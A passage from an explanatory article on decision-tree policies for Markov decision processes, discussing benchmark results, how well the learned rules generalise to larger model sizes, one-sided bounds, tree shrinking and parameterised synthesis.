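| Philosophers, someone eats (max) | 4 | 34 | out of resources | 1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Mars rover, growing n (max) | n = 1 | n = 55,000 | out of resources | 0.20 | runs too long | runs too long |
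| Ethernet, all stations succeed (max) | 2 and 3 stations | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Consensus protocol, disagreement (max) | 2 and 3 processes | 7 processes | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man, crash (min) | 5 steps | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mars rover, growing x (max) | x = 0.01 | x = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 | runs too long | runs too long |

Azeem and colleagues count 13 of the 21 cases as near-optimal. Of the other eight, the trees beat smart sampling in two. Learning a tree usually took less than five seconds, but it took about three minutes for the one model that needed a larger training version.

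In seven of the 13 successes, including the philosophers, random choices did just as well, at the two decimal places reported and allowing for sampling error. Smart sampling does badly on the philosophers because it tries fixed policies, and a fixed policy that takes them round a cycle once will repeat it forever. Fresh random choices eventually break out of any such cycle.

Later work confirms that many of these benchmarks are easy. In *dtControl2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest tree within a permitted distance of the optimum. For 18 of 38 benchmark problems, a distance of 0.01 allowed a tree with no questions, which takes the same action wherever it is available and a random one elsewhere. One of the 18, a mutual exclusion protocol, is also among the 13 successes.

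The Ethernet and FireWire cases are better evidence, because random choices fail there and Storm could still compute the true optimum. As the number of Ethernet stations grew from three to five to eight, the lowest possible probability fell from 0.59 to 0.21 to 0.04, and the tree's values were 0.59, 0.21 and 0.03. The 0.03 is below the optimum only because it comes from a simulation with a permitted error of 0.05, which took more than five and a half hours. With 13 stations, Azeem and colleagues had a policy but could not evaluate it within their limits.

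With 34 philosophers, by contrast, exact evaluation took about two seconds, probably because the tree was trained on four philosophers and contains only their actions. The other 30 never move, so the induced Markov chain stays small. This is harmless if the goal is for *someone* to eat, but the policy would fail if everyone had to.

### Rules that did not carry over

The Ethernet model shows the same limitation. When all stations have to get their messages through, a good policy must take every station into account, but a tree trained on two and three stations contains no tests on the fourth or fifth. With five stations, the tree achieved 0.05, while 1,000 randomly drawn fixed policies averaged 0.24. Even with three stations, which it had been trained on, it achieved only 0.52 compared with an optimum of 0.86, possibly because the lists for two and three stations conflict and no single tree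 fits both.

Azeem and colleagues used this case to study the choice of training versions, but they evaluated the trees only on two stations. All four choices gave values of about 0.92 there, so the comparison could not show how badly the trees do with more stations.

Pac-Man is another form of the battery problem. The parameter is the number of steps for which Pac-Man has to avoid the ghosts, and a policy for surviving five steps doesn't specify what to do at the sixth. The tree was optimal for five steps but almost certain to crash for 200, where the best policy crashes with a probability of only 0.55.

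In the last row of the table, the parameter x changes the model's probabilities but not its states. The best policy depends on x, but x isn't a state variable, so the tree can't branch on it. The value of the tree's policy therefore stayed at 0.20 while the optimum rose to 0.67. Adding x as a variable and training on several of its values might help. Azeem and colleagues don't explain why the trees also did badly on the consensus protocol.

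### A bound on one side only

If the Markov chain induced by a tree is small enough, a model checker can compute its value. Otherwise, simulation can estimate it. When the goal is to maximise a probability, this value is also a lower bound on what the best policy achieves.

The method does not provide an upper bound. For the consensus protocol with 13 processes, the tree's exact value is 0.05, so the highest possible probability of disagreement is at least 0.05. It is probably much higher, since it was 0.34 with five processes and 0.38 with seven. The lower bound of 0.05 shows that disagreement can occur with a probability of at least 0.04, but an engineer could not use it to show that the probability always stays below 0.1.

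Azeem and colleagues extrapolate to judge how far the tree is from the optimum. If it matches Storm at every size that Storm can solve, they take this as a sign that it stays close to optimal at larger sizes. This is reasonable evidence, but the robot with the four-trip battery would have passed such a test at two, three and four parcels. The evidence is stronger if the solved versions are much larger than those used for training, as they were for the Ethernet model with eight stations.

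As with a sampled front, comparing a trained network with a tree can show that the network isn't optimal, but not that it is.

### Smaller trees and proofs for every size

Much of the work since 2024 has tried to shrink trees for a single solved model. Kinská and colleagues first remove the states where the decision hardly matters. They learn a tree from the rest, have Storm compute its value, and learn a more detailed tree if the loss is too large. To minimise the expected time until two Ethernet stations have sent their messages, an earlier tool needed a tree with 125 nodes, counting both questions and actions. Theirs needed five nodes for a permitted loss of 10⁻⁶ and three for 0.01. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) shrank a tree for a model with 1.5 million states by 90 per cent while losing 1 per cent of the optimal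 performance.

A person can read a tree with five nodes and might notice that the battery appears in none of them. But the guarantee covers only the version of the model that Storm solved, and simplifying the tree can remove something that a larger version needs. Suppose each parcel brings a 0.005 probability of a hazard that needs special treatment. In a version with one parcel, the loss from ignoring the hazard is at most 0.005, so a tool permitted a loss of 0.01 can leave the hazard out of the tree. With 100 parcels, the hazard occurs at least once in about 39 per cent of runs.

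Less work has examined how well such rules scale to larger models. Azeem (2025), in *Scalable Solutions for Decision-Making Systems Using Explainable Policy Representations*, calls for tests on more diverse benchmarks and plans to extend the approach to games with two opposing players. Research on automated planning offers a way to run such tests. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) describes experiments that test a trained policy on randomly generated tasks of a given size until the share it solves is known to within a 10 per cent interval with 90 per cent confidence. The size then increases, and the test stops when the policy solves fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks or reaches a maximum size. An earlier paper, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2025), found that a single training run produces several versions of a policy, and that the method used to choose one affects how far it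 scales.

Neural networks can fail in the same way as trees. For example, the two taxi networks never completed a third job. Gross suggests verifying a policy on a whole family of models and feeding the failures back to the language model that wrote the policy.

Even so, checking sizes one by one leaves infinitely many unchecked. Maderbacher and Bloem (*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, 2025) prove that a generalised program works for every value of its parameters. In one of their examples, a robot shuttles between two ends of a track while the wind pushes it about, and the parameters are the positions of the ends. Their tool solves a few small versions, merges the solutions into one program and tries to prove it correct for all tracks. If the proof fails, the tool finds parameter values for which the program fails, solves that version too and starts again. For the robot with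 the four-trip battery, this kind of loop would find a number of parcels above four for which the program fails and add it to the training versions.

The tool handled all but two of its benchmarks, but it works only for systems without probabilities. Maderbacher and Bloem also prove that the general problem is undecidable, so for some tasks the loop never ends.
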